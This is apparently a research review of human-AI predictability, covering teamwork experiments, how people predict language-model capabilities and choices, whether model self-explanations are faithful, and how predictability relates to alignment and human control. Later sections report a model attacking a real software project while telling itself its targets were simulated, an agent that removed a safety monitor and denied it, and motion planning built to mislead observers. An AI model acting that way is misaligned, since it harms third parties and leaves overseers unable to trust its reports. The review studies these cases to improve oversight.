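Siu and colleagues suggest that designers should train agents to avoid moves that look irrational, even if some of them are good in the long run. They compare such moves to the 37th move of a Go game between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake and turned out to be decisive. A partner who sees such a move may lose trust in the agent before the move helps the team. Avoiding these moves would lose the team some points. The agent could instead explain them beforehand, which is against the rules of Hanabi but possible in most workplaces. The researchers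 also warn that preferences may differ in other settings, such as an assembly line, where people may want a partner who repeats the same actions.

### Partners that leave people something to do

People can dislike a partner whose intentions are perfectly clear. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a game where a person and an AI agent catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. Players click on a target, and the program steers them to it. A marker shows which target each player is chasing. One version has up to 5 targets on the screen at a time, and the other has up to 15.

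All five agents planned up to three catches ahead, but they took different account of the person:

- **Ignorant** paid no attention to what the person was doing.
- **Omit** left the person's chosen target alone, along with any others on the person's path.
- **Divide** also kept to the half of the field away from the person.
- **Delay** behaved like Omit but paused before choosing each new target.
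- **Bottom-Feeder** also left the person's targets alone, and went for the least valuable of the rest.

Each of the 287 participants played with two of the agents and chose between them. The Ignorant agent scored the most points itself, but its human partners scored the fewest. Omit gave up some of its own points, but its partners gained nearly as many or more. With 5 targets, Ignorant's teams had the highest total, closely followed by Omit's. With 15, Omit's teams did slightly better, though the difference was not significant. People chose the Ignorant agent in only 20% of comparisons with 5 targets and 23% with 15, compared with 65% and 62% for Omit.

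Other preferences did lower team scores. With 5 targets, people chose Bottom-Feeder, which left the valuable targets to them, slightly more often than Omit, although teams with Bottom-Feeder scored less. With 15 targets, there were plenty for both players, and ignoring the valuable ones became obviously wasteful. Bottom-Feeder's share fell from 67% to 44%, and Divide became the most popular agent.

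The gap between the person's score and the agent's was a better predictor of which agent people chose than either score alone, neither of which was useful. People preferred agents that scored about as much as they did, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. With 5 targets, they also avoided agents that caught targets the person was already chasing. One participant said that a more considerate agent "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate".

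Legibility cannot explain these preferences. The markers showed what every agent was chasing, and people's ratings of how well they understood the agent's intentions did not differ between agents. Their ratings of how well the agent understood *their* intentions helped predict their choices in both versions of the game. In this experiment, people cared whether the agent took account of what they were about to do, which is the other half of mutual predictability. The considerate agents did not have to predict this, because the program gave them the target the person had clicked on.

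### Seeing a partner's settings and choosing them

A partner can also become more predictable because people decide how it should behave. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained an Overcooked agent with adjustable preferences for certain jobs. During training, the agent earned the usual reward for each soup plus a personal bonus or penalty for doing a job itself:

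r′ = r + Σ ψ_k(situation, actions | ω_k)

Here r is the usual reward, ψ_k is the bonus or penalty for job k, and ω_k is its setting. The agent sees the settings, which change at random between training games, so a single policy learns to behave in many ways. After training, a person can set each job to "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage".

In the main experiment, 116 people each played in two kitchens with three versions of this agent. They could choose the settings of one version and see, but not change, the settings of another. The third version's settings were hidden. They played three rounds with each version in each kitchen, rated it after every round, and then chose one version for a final round.

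At equal scores, people rated the agent as more predictable when they could see its settings, by about 2 points on a 21-step scale. Letting them choose the settings did not significantly raise this rating further, but it did make them rate the agent as more effective and more enjoyable, by nearly a point each, than when they could only see the settings. Most people chose the version that let them choose the settings for the final round.

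The settings people chose suggest that some would give up points for a more predictable partner. In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage the agent to do one job and discourage it from doing the other, although other settings scored as well or better on average. They earned a bonus for each dish, so they had a reason to choose the highest-scoring settings. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret these choices as a preference for predictability, because an agent with one main job is easier to anticipate.

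There are other explanations, though. People had only three rounds in each kitchen to try nine combinations of settings, so they may not have known which was best. They may also have wanted a clear job for themselves, as Mayer and colleagues' participants seemed to. In the kitchen where the agent had to do both jobs, the great majority encouraged both, so people did not insist on a specialised partner when that was impractical.

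Ratings of predictability also rose with the score, by about 0.9 points for each extra dish. Good teamwork may make a partner seem more predictable, as Dragan and colleagues suspected in the tea experiment, or people may score more with a partner they can predict. When people felt that the agent had ignored its settings, they rated it less effective and less enjoyable, and these ratings fell further if they had chosen the settings themselves. An unreliable control could therefore leave people less satisfied than a simple display.

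### When legibility is worth its cost

A robot can sometimes be legible without being less efficient, for example when it reaches for one of two objects that are far apart. HA2 raised both the team's score and people's ratings of how understandable it was. A designer should therefore look for a method that is both efficient and easy to follow before trading one for the other.

Where there is a real trade-off, the packing example shows what matters. Let m be the team's result when the person fails to anticipate the agent, h the result when the person succeeds, and p the chance of success. The average is m + p(h − m). If m is the same for both methods, the legible one is better when

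p_legible · (h_legible − m) > p_fast · (h_fast − m)

In the example, this is 0.9 × 5 against 0.6 × 6, or 4.5 against 3.6. The harm done by a wrong guess can change which method is better. If a wrong guess ruins the whole round, so that m is 0 instead of 4, the legible method averages 8.1 and the fast one 6.0. People would then have to anticipate the fast method 81% of the time for it to match the legible one. If a wrong guess does little harm and m is 8, the fast method averages 9.2 and the legible one 8.9. Legibility is therefore more valuable in a robot that could hit someone than in one that might fetch an unneeded ingredient.

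Legibility is also more useful when partners are new to each other. Suppose people start by anticipating the fast method 60% of the time and improve by one percentage point per round, while the legible method stays at 90%. The fast method matches the legible method's output in the 16th round, but the team does not make up the boxes it lost until the 31st. A hospital robot that meets different visitors every day may never reach that point. Two partners who work together for years would reach it almost at once, and could start with the legible method and gradually change to the fast one.

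The same reasoning supports a moderate amount of legibility. In both the tunnels and the shared-control simulation, a medium setting produced most of the improvement. Designers also have to test with people, since a simulated observer does not get annoyed or stop trusting the agent.

A person's preference matters in itself, and it can also affect the team's result. A player who has given up on an agent no longer tries to anticipate it, so p may fall instead of rising with practice. An employee may stop using a system. The Hanabi experiments lasted at most two and a half hours, which is too short to show whether people come to like a fast partner as they learn its habits.

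*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* offers two questionnaires. One measures how cooperative a partner seems during a single task, and the other measures the sense of being a team, which may develop over repeated tasks. Researchers could use both over several weeks, while also testing how well people predict their partner, to find out whether people still dislike a partner after they have learned to predict it.

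## Whether people can predict language-model agents

A language-model agent has far more possible actions than a cook in Overcooked, who chooses among six at each step, or a Hanabi player, who chooses among at most 20. When planning a trip or repairing a program, the agent can write any message, search query or command, and it may work for hours before anyone looks at the result. However, it can state its plan in words, while a robot arm can reveal its goal only through its path. A stated plan helps people predict the agent only if they draw the right conclusions from it and the agent then follows it.

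In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why language-model agents are hard to anticipate. The agents revise their course as they work, so nobody can know the whole sequence of actions at the start. Their reports and explanations read fluently even when they lack a sound basis. They may also change between sessions, when their developers update the model or when they gain new tools or memories. People could learn to anticipate the fast packing robot with practice over many rounds, but what they learn about a language-model agent can be out of date after such a change.

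Nobody can forecast every command a language-model agent will run, so people have to predict its behavior in less detail, starting with whether it can do the job.

### Guessing what a model can do

Someone who learns that a colleague can do calculus will trust that colleague with arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such inferences the human generalization function. They write it as

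b(x | x′, f)

which is the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly, after seeing how f answered a different question, x′.

If people rely on this rule to decide what to use a model for, the more capable model can do worse in practice. In one of the researchers' examples, the first model can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at the easier single-variable kind. A user who tries both might trust the first only with arithmetic and the second with all of mathematics. If the user then asks the second model equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, it gets a third of them wrong, while the first gets all its arithmetic questions right.

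To measure the function, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks in standard tests. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one changed nobody's estimate for the other, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs where it would. BERT did this fairly well, which means people generalise in consistent ways.

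The researchers then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight models:

score = y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The score rises with confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and α sets how much more the doubt counts. For a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure it is right, α is 99.

For users who needed to be only 50% sure, GPT-4 had the highest average score, 0.569. For those who needed to be 99% sure, it had the lowest, 0.379, and a much weaker model called Alpaca had the highest, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the gap of 0.013 is small and is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on estimated beliefs. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, so their specific failures are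 a poor guide to those of current models.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people make such errors because they expect problems that are hard for people to be hard for an AI too. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of their 414 school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and it did no worse on the problems that people found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on those problems, although human difficulty affected their forecasts about half as strongly as it affected forecasts about a person.

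In another of their experiments, 117 people assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or the AI, and saw whether each answer was right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The human-like manner here led more people to misjudge where the AI would succeed.

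*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI's failures on easy tasks put people off more than its failures on hard ones, as would be expected if people judge an AI by human standards of difficulty. The 577 participants could use an AI to produce diagrams, and the researchers inserted errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of its work, on either easier or harder diagrams. Participants used the AI less when it made more errors, but errors on easier diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on harder ones. Perhaps people who can see how often a tool fails have less need to infer its ability from the kind of failure.

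### Guessing what a model will choose

An agent that books a flight or divides a budget often chooses between options that are all acceptable, and the best one depends on what the user wants. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) tested whether people can predict such choices. Three hundred Americans made nine economic decisions, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close to GPT-4o's average choice.

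In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen than to what the model chose. Participants' predictions also leaned towards their own choices. The researchers combine the two tendencies in one formula:

predicted choice = ρ · own choice + (1 − ρ) · average human choice + r · bias

The bias is the difference between the model's choice and the average human choice. A person who predicts perfectly has a ρ of 0 and an r of 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that people give away 30 tokens on average and the model gives 50, so the bias is 20. Someone who would give 10, with a ρ of 0.4 and an r of 0.2, predicts that the model will give (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 30) + (0.2 × 20) = 26 tokens, just over half of what it will give.

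Another 300 people predicted other participants' choices instead. Their predictions leaned towards their own choices about as much, but were substantially more accurate. This result supports a 2004 warning by Klein, Woods and colleagues that assuming a partner will react as you would works better with people than with machines.

People who had used AI more did not predict GPT-4o more accurately, and their own preferences influenced their predictions about as much as those of less experienced users did. Newer models may choose more as people expect, but that would not stop people's preferences from influencing their predictions. If people with different preferences each expect the same model to choose as they would, most of them will be wrong whatever it chooses.

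The researchers also showed that a better model can leave such users worse off. Suppose a user notices only half of a model's error and should hand over a decision only if the actual error is below 10. A model with an error of 22 appears to have an error of 11, so the user keeps the decision. An improved model with an error of 18 appears to have an error of 9, so the user hands over the decision and gets a worse result.

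### Whether a model's explanations help

A good explanation of a language model's answer, given by the model itself, should help people predict how it will answer related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this property counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. A person sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then infers how the model would answer a related question. The researchers measure how widely an explanation supports such inferences (its generality) and how often the inferences match the model's real answers (its precision).

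*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked whether dolphins swim, answers yes, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The user then expects it to answer yes for starfish too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the user about the model, even though both answers are correct.

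Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 people yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and asked them to predict its answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same questions twice. Even so, confidence that rises much more than accuracy is bad for joint work, because people who are sure of a prediction are less likely to prepare for being wrong.

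Participants' written reasons show that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also settled the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned, participants had to guess. Some also dropped a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that did not affect the model's next answer.

The results look better when other models do the predicting. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. In one task, for example, the model judged whether a patient had heart disease, and the second patient differed from the first in at most two details. Five other models predicted the second answer with and without the explanation of the first. The researchers measured the gain as a share of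 the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. Explanations from the 18 models produced gains of 11% to 37%.

Much of this gain does not come from information specific to the model. Most of it remained when the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. But the models' own explanations produced a larger gain in all five model families, so they do contain some extra information about how the models decide.

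Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on again. Explanations also helped least with moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

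These figures probably overstate how much people would benefit. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a strong language-model judge and about 31 for a weaker one, but by only 2 for people. The comparison is rough, because the judges saw explanations from three models and people saw only GPT-4's. But on the questions people answered, their predictions matched the judge's only about 60% of the time, so a model is a poor substitute for a human observer.

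Both studies also used questions with two possible answers. Limpijankit and colleagues point out that in open-ended work, people can rarely predict a model's exact output from an explanation. Someone who knows that a model's news summaries always include the key event can infer that one about the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but cannot predict the wording. For an agent, it may be useful to predict something like the subtasks in Overcooked rather than the individual steps.

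### Seeing the plan first

A plan written before the work starts describes the agent's intended actions at about that level. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people supervise a language-model agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent while it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

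The researchers checked whether people trusted the plan when it was good and distrusted it when it was flawed. In the three tasks with a sound plan, between 75% and 97% of each group judged it correctly. In the three with an imperfect plan, only 3% to 27% did. People evidently accepted most plans that looked plausible. Being able to edit a plan did not improve their judgements, and it slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, mainly because people spoiled some that were already right.

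Editing did help when the fault was visible in the plan. In one task, the agent's plan put two actions into a single step, and the agent then missed one of the payments. Some participants repaired the plan, and the task then succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases, compared with none for people who could not edit.

In another task, the plan was correct, but one step was simply to select an itinerary, so people could not tell from the plan which one the agent would choose. The agent often chose one that did not fit the request. People who could intervene during the work got the right result in 22% or 23% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for those who could not.

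The study does not settle whether plans help people foresee an agent's actions. Every participant saw a plan, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers measured trust instead of asking for predictions. Researchers could pause the agent and ask people to predict what it will do, as they could in Overcooked. But the questions would have to cover choices like the itinerary, since anyone can predict that an agent will follow the next step in its plan.

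Supervision also takes effort. Participants who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who supervised execution reported more effort. If an agent that works for hours asked for approval at every step, the person would have little time for anything else.

### Whether the person and the model expect the same things

The agent also has to anticipate the person. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) compared the expectations users expressed, 2.91 on average, with those predicted by six models. The strongest model covered only about 40% of them, even when it could list far more than three. Models were more likely to anticipate wishes about organisation and presentation than those that depended on practical constraints, rules or the details of the task. For example, an agent can deliver a well-organised travel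 plan that breaks the expense rules of the user's employer.

*TUX* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how similarly people and models see things. Its Tacit Understanding Index uses a task based on the party game Wavelength. A player sees a cue, such as a coworker who takes credit for your idea, and places it on a scale from confronting them directly to letting it go. The closer a person's placements are to a model's, the higher the index.

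The researchers compared 241 people with 200 agents built from four fairly small models and given individual personality profiles. People's placements were closer to those of the agent with the most similar profile than to those of a random agent, but the effect was small (d = 0.27), so a matching profile reproduces only a little of how a person sees things.

In this task, participants estimated where a like-minded peer would place each cue, and the agents answered for themselves. The index therefore measures similarity, not how well either side predicts the other. Similarity still matters for prediction, because He, Shorrer and Xia found that people tend to expect a model to choose as they would. If people do this, they will predict a similar model well and a dissimilar one badly.

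Lou and colleagues propose a measure that is closer to joint work. They start from a theory that team members need to notice the same things, understand them in compatible ways and form compatible expectations of what will happen next. Their measure, which they call congruence, is the agreement between the person's and the AI's projections of how the task will unfold. For example, both could state which parts of a project will be finished by noon and what is most likely to go wrong, so that a disagreement would show up before it caused any harm.

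Lou and colleagues propose this without testing it in an experiment, and they warn that agreement at one moment may not last once the agent revises its plan. The two partners would have to compare projections repeatedly. They could also agree and both be wrong, including about what the agent will do.

### What a model says and what it does

During a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a software project run by people not involved in the test. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Its researchers then replayed the situation in simulations and separately asked the model about what it was doing.

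In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. While working, it frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

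A model can respond differently to a direct question about harm than to a long task that rewards progress, much as GPT-5.2 stopped following its principle when the men and women changed places. A supervisor who asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would be harmful, and relied on the answer, would often have made the wrong prediction. The replays predicted its behavior better because they gave the model the task and let it act.

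## What predictability shows about alignment

Researchers replayed the July 2026 incident and could predict from the replays that Mythos 5 would often attack, but that did not make the attacks more acceptable. An AI system is aligned, in the usual sense, if it tries to do what the people it works for want. One view is that predictability is part of alignment, because a partner that shares your goal can still hurt you if you cannot anticipate what it will do. Another is that predictability is a means to alignment, because people can correct only what they can foresee. A third is that the two are independent, because a system can be predictably harmful or unpredictably helpful.

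### Sharing a goal and still doing harm

Self-play agents in Overcooked shared a goal with people and still kept colliding with them. The collisions reduced the number of soups they delivered in the game, but a similar failure between two cars could kill people.

The Overcooked experiments are also relevant to alignment because they test part of an assistance game, a model in which a person and an agent pursue an objective that only the person knows. The agent has to learn the objective and coordinate with the person. Doing both at once is very hard for current learning methods except in simple settings. Most research has therefore focused on learning the objective, usually with a single agent that learns from a person's demonstrations or choices. The Overcooked experiments give the agent the true objective and test only whether it can coordinate. If assistance games are the right approach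 to alignment, researchers will have to solve the coordination problem too.

Because the researchers supply the objective, success in Overcooked cannot show that an agent would have learned the right objective. It also provides little evidence about inner alignment, the problem of whether training has given an agent the objective its designers intended.

An agent that predicts people well may not understand what they want. Suppose two players win if they both say "heads" or both say "tails". With a human partner, "heads" is a sensible choice, but with an arbitrary machine, neither choice is better. Coordinating with people therefore takes some knowledge of people in particular. But an agent that only adapts to whatever it meets might treat a human cook like any other moving object in the kitchen. It could learn to rely on the cook always stepping aside without learning that the cook dislikes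 doing so.

The claim that predictability is part of alignment is also too broad. If an agent works alone on a mathematical proof and a computer checks the result, nobody has to anticipate its steps. The claim is much stronger in joint work, because partners who accept the Basic Compact commit to being reasonably predictable. Whether an agent that breaks this commitment is misaligned or just a bad colleague depends on how broadly one defines "misaligned".

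### What people need in order to correct an agent

The idea that predictability is a means to alignment has its fullest statement in work on meaningful human control. The term comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and the core idea is that people should stay in control of such systems and so remain morally responsible for what they do. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, start from two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had proposed:

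- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature and ignores humidity.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour and possible effects.

Tracking is close to alignment, and tracing is closer to predictability. The theory requires both, which makes sense only if a system can have one without the other. For example, a vehicle might respond to all the right reasons even though nobody understands how.

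To turn the theory into engineering, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties that a system should have. One is that the people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, their roles, and each other's abilities and limits. They give the example of a driver who believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. Neither steers the car, though each may be behaving sensibly given its representation of the other's role.

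Another property is that people can act on what they foresee. The researchers express it as an ordering:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over something they cannot control, or responsibility for something they have no authority over. A car that waits until the last second to warn its driver violates this principle, because the driver has full authority but no time to act. So does a hiring system if the manager using it has the final say but only approves its recommendations. The other two properties are an explicit limit on the situations in which the system should operate, and a link from each of its actions to people who know they are responsible.

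The framework came out of discussions between engineers, philosophers and designers, who illustrated it with driving and hiring but did not test it. It still helps show where the slogan about foresight is wrong. People can often correct things they did not foresee, for instance by cancelling a bad booking or stopping a robot that has surprised them. Foresight is essential when the harm is fast or permanent, but it is never enough by itself. People also need time to act, and the driver with one second's warning has too little.

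### Robots that learn values and explain themselves

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether understanding an agent helps people correct it. In its computer game, three robot scouts look for a safe route across an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares. On the way they can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map or collect resources. Only the human commander knows how much each goal matters on the mission, expressed as a percentage.

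In each round, each scout proposes one move, and the commander accepts or rejects each proposal. The scouts assume that an accepted proposal fits the commander's values better than a rejected one. They also assume that the commander is trying to teach them, and so chooses whichever of the eight combinations of answers brings their estimate of those values closest to the truth. If the commander accepts a slow route past several devices and rejects a quick one, the scouts infer that devices matter more than time.

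The 135 participants formed three groups of 45. The first group saw only the proposals. The second also got a one-sentence reason for each, for example that the route was among the best for saving time. The third got both, plus a fuller explanation of the move's costs and of how the scouts' estimate of the commander's values was changing. The scouts learned and planned the same way in all three groups.

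The researchers compared the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true one, using a measure called Kendall's τ. With four goals there are six pairs to compare, so if no goals tie,

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / 6

τ is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for guesswork. The scouts' τ was 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, they ordered about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs correctly. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

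Participants also estimated what the scouts currently believed about the commander's values. Those who saw only proposals were no more accurate at the end of the game than at the beginning. Both groups that received explanations improved, and the group with full explanations was the most accurate from the halfway point onwards.

This is direct evidence that people can correct an agent better when they understand it. The scouts' software was identical, so they can only have learned more because people gave them more useful feedback. Full explanations gave people a more accurate picture of the scouts than brief ones did, but did not significantly improve what the scouts learned. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people had no attention to spare for the extra detail, or that eight possible answers were too few for them to make use of it.

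The participants estimated the scouts' values but did not predict their next moves, so the study measures only part of what this kind of teamwork needs. It also leaves open whether the participants' better estimates improved the team's results. The scouts' explanations were honest because the software generated them from the estimates the scouts used.

### The same mathematics can hide a goal

Predictability and alignment are independent by definition. The formula for legibility does not depend on whether the goal is good, so a robot arm that swings wide to show that it is about to take your wallet scores as highly as one that shows it is about to pass you a cup. An unpredictable action can also serve the intended goal. Hardly anyone foresaw AlphaGo's 37th move, but it helped to win the game.

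Predictability can still be useful when an agent is harmful, because people who know what a robot will do can put their wallets away or decline to use it. The more serious problem is that an agent with something to hide can control what people predict it will do.

Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, plan movements that are clear to some observers and misleading to others. They use Dragan and Srinivasa's definition of legibility and simply reverse it:

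Illegibility[path] = 1 − Legibility[path]

Each observer sees part of the area and has a "motive", M, between −1 (hostile) and 1 (friendly). The planner looks for the path that does best on

Σ M · Legibility, over friendly observers + Σ |M| · Illegibility, over hostile observers

counting only the part of the path that each observer can see. To mislead a hostile observer, the planner can put a decoy in place of the true goal in the legibility formula. The robot then exaggerates its movement towards something it does not want. It can also stay out of the hostile observer's sight. As Yammanuru and colleagues note, the group that developed legible motion had described deceptive versions of it by 2014, including one that signals a randomly chosen goal at each moment.

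In the reaching example, a small detour is enough to mislead the observer. The robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and its target is the object at (1, 4), but it first moves to (−1, 1), towards the object at (−1, 4). The observer now gives the wrong object a probability of about 0.95, although the complete path is only 22% longer than the straight one. Adding M₀, the observer's suspicion that none of the expected explanations is right, does not help, because up to this point the hand has moved exactly as an honest robot's would if its target were the left-hand object.

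In one simulation, a friendly and a hostile observer watched areas that partly overlapped. On the straight path, the legibility score was 0.44 for both. With a decoy, it rose to 0.54 for the friendly observer and fell to 0.29 for the hostile one. In another simulation, with a single hostile observer and goals in opposite directions, the observer was almost certain of the wrong goal for a while and changed its estimate only about three quarters of the way through.

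All the observers were programs that used the same inference formula as the planner, so we don't know how easily these paths would mislead people. Someone who saw the trick repeatedly might learn to recognise it. In the simulations, when one observer could see everything that the other saw, misleading the hostile observer also made the movement less legible to the friendly one. This suggests that an agent would find it hard to deceive a supervisor without confusing its other partners if they were all given the same view and reasoned alike.

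Legible behaviour informs people only if the agent is trying to inform them. Designers can assume this of a robot whose planner they wrote, but not of an agent whose goals are in doubt, so that agent's legible behaviour is poor evidence that its goals are good. Language makes the problem worse because an agent can make a false statement without even having to take a longer route. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Anyone who relied on the denial would have been wrong, whether or not it was a deliberate lie.

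### Trust in agents that seem understandable

People can trust an agent too much even when it isn't hiding anything. They may assume a pleasant, fluent agent is predictable when nobody has checked whether people can say what it will do. In the tea experiment, the robot that was easiest to work with got credit for being predictable.

The scout game also shows that people's trust in an AI can be unrelated to how well they understand it. Explanations clearly improved people's understanding of the scouts, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the scouts. The researchers point out that the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so people had little reason to distrust them, whether or not they understood them. If people base their trust on past success, it will be highest just before the first serious failure.

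Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think the remedy for overreliance is a better understanding of the AI's limits. They also warn that a driver who rarely has to act may lose attention and skill, so a reliable car can make its driver less able to cope when the car does something unexpected.

How much should a long record of predictable, helpful behaviour reassure us? Suppose, with invented figures, that we are 90% sure an agent shares our goals, and that it then behaves well for 100 days. If an agent with other goals would have given itself away on 2% of days, its chance of getting through all 100 is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Our confidence should rise to

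0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.13) ≈ 0.985

But if an agent with other goals would also have behaved well on all 100 days, perhaps because it had nothing to gain yet from behaving badly, our confidence should stay at 90%. We have become much better at predicting what the agent we observed does on ordinary days, but we have learned nothing about its goals. We can learn more about them only from situations in which the two kinds of agent would act differently.

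### Fixed rules or judgement

Developers of language models have to decide how predictable their models should be. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, contrasts giving a model clear rules with relying on its good judgement in context. According to Anthropic, rules make behaviour more predictable and transparent in advance, and make violations easier to identify. They also do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and they make a model harder to manipulate.

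Even so, Anthropic wants Claude mainly to apply broad principles, because rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Suppose an assistant must never disclose medical records, and a paramedic asks it what an unconscious patient is allergic to. The assistant would predictably refuse, and the refusal could kill the patient. The company keeps fixed rules, which it calls hard constraints, for some especially high-stakes behaviour.

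In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic explains that it puts safety and the hard constraints above Claude's own ethics mainly because its attempt to give Claude good values might fail. Predictability here is a safeguard against misalignment, as in the second of the three views, but with the pessimism made explicit.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the corresponding document for its GPT models, on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company asks for good judgement in situations that instructions don't address, within the bounds of human intent and oversight. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, as Constantin reports, and firm limits apply only where people need protection. OpenAI had explained in March that every policy and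 instruction has a level of authority, and that the higher one wins when two conflict. For example, a user can override a default against abuse by asking for a speech that mocks them, but cannot override the limit on help with making a bomb.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that this hierarchy has not fundamentally changed. He contrasts the Spec's principles of action with the emphasis on character in Claude's constitution. The new text, which he quotes, describes two opposite dangers. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not foresee, while one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. OpenAI says the model should raise the point and let the person decide, for example by asking whether they might regret an angry email. This also makes the model easier to predict,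 since the person hears about its doubts before it acts on them.

Both companies have set a few fixed limits and left much else to judgement, and neither document shows that people can predict the resulting behaviour. A rule helps people predict behaviour only if they know the rule and it clearly covers the case. People can most easily anticipate judgement when they would judge the same way themselves. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany considers the constitution a real contribution to transparency, even though many parts offer broad principles rather than clear-cut rules. Such transparency helps outsiders interpret a decision, which is easier than predicting one.

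The Spec also has a new section on oversight. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that it should make its actions legible. These are the right things to ask for if people can correct only what they can see coming. But an agent that conceals its goals is already disobeying the instruction to be legible, so the instruction can't reveal it. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

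Developers have to test a model to find out what it will do, and a test predicts its behavior well only if the model acts the same way when it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated. Under the new Spec, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all of an action's effects.
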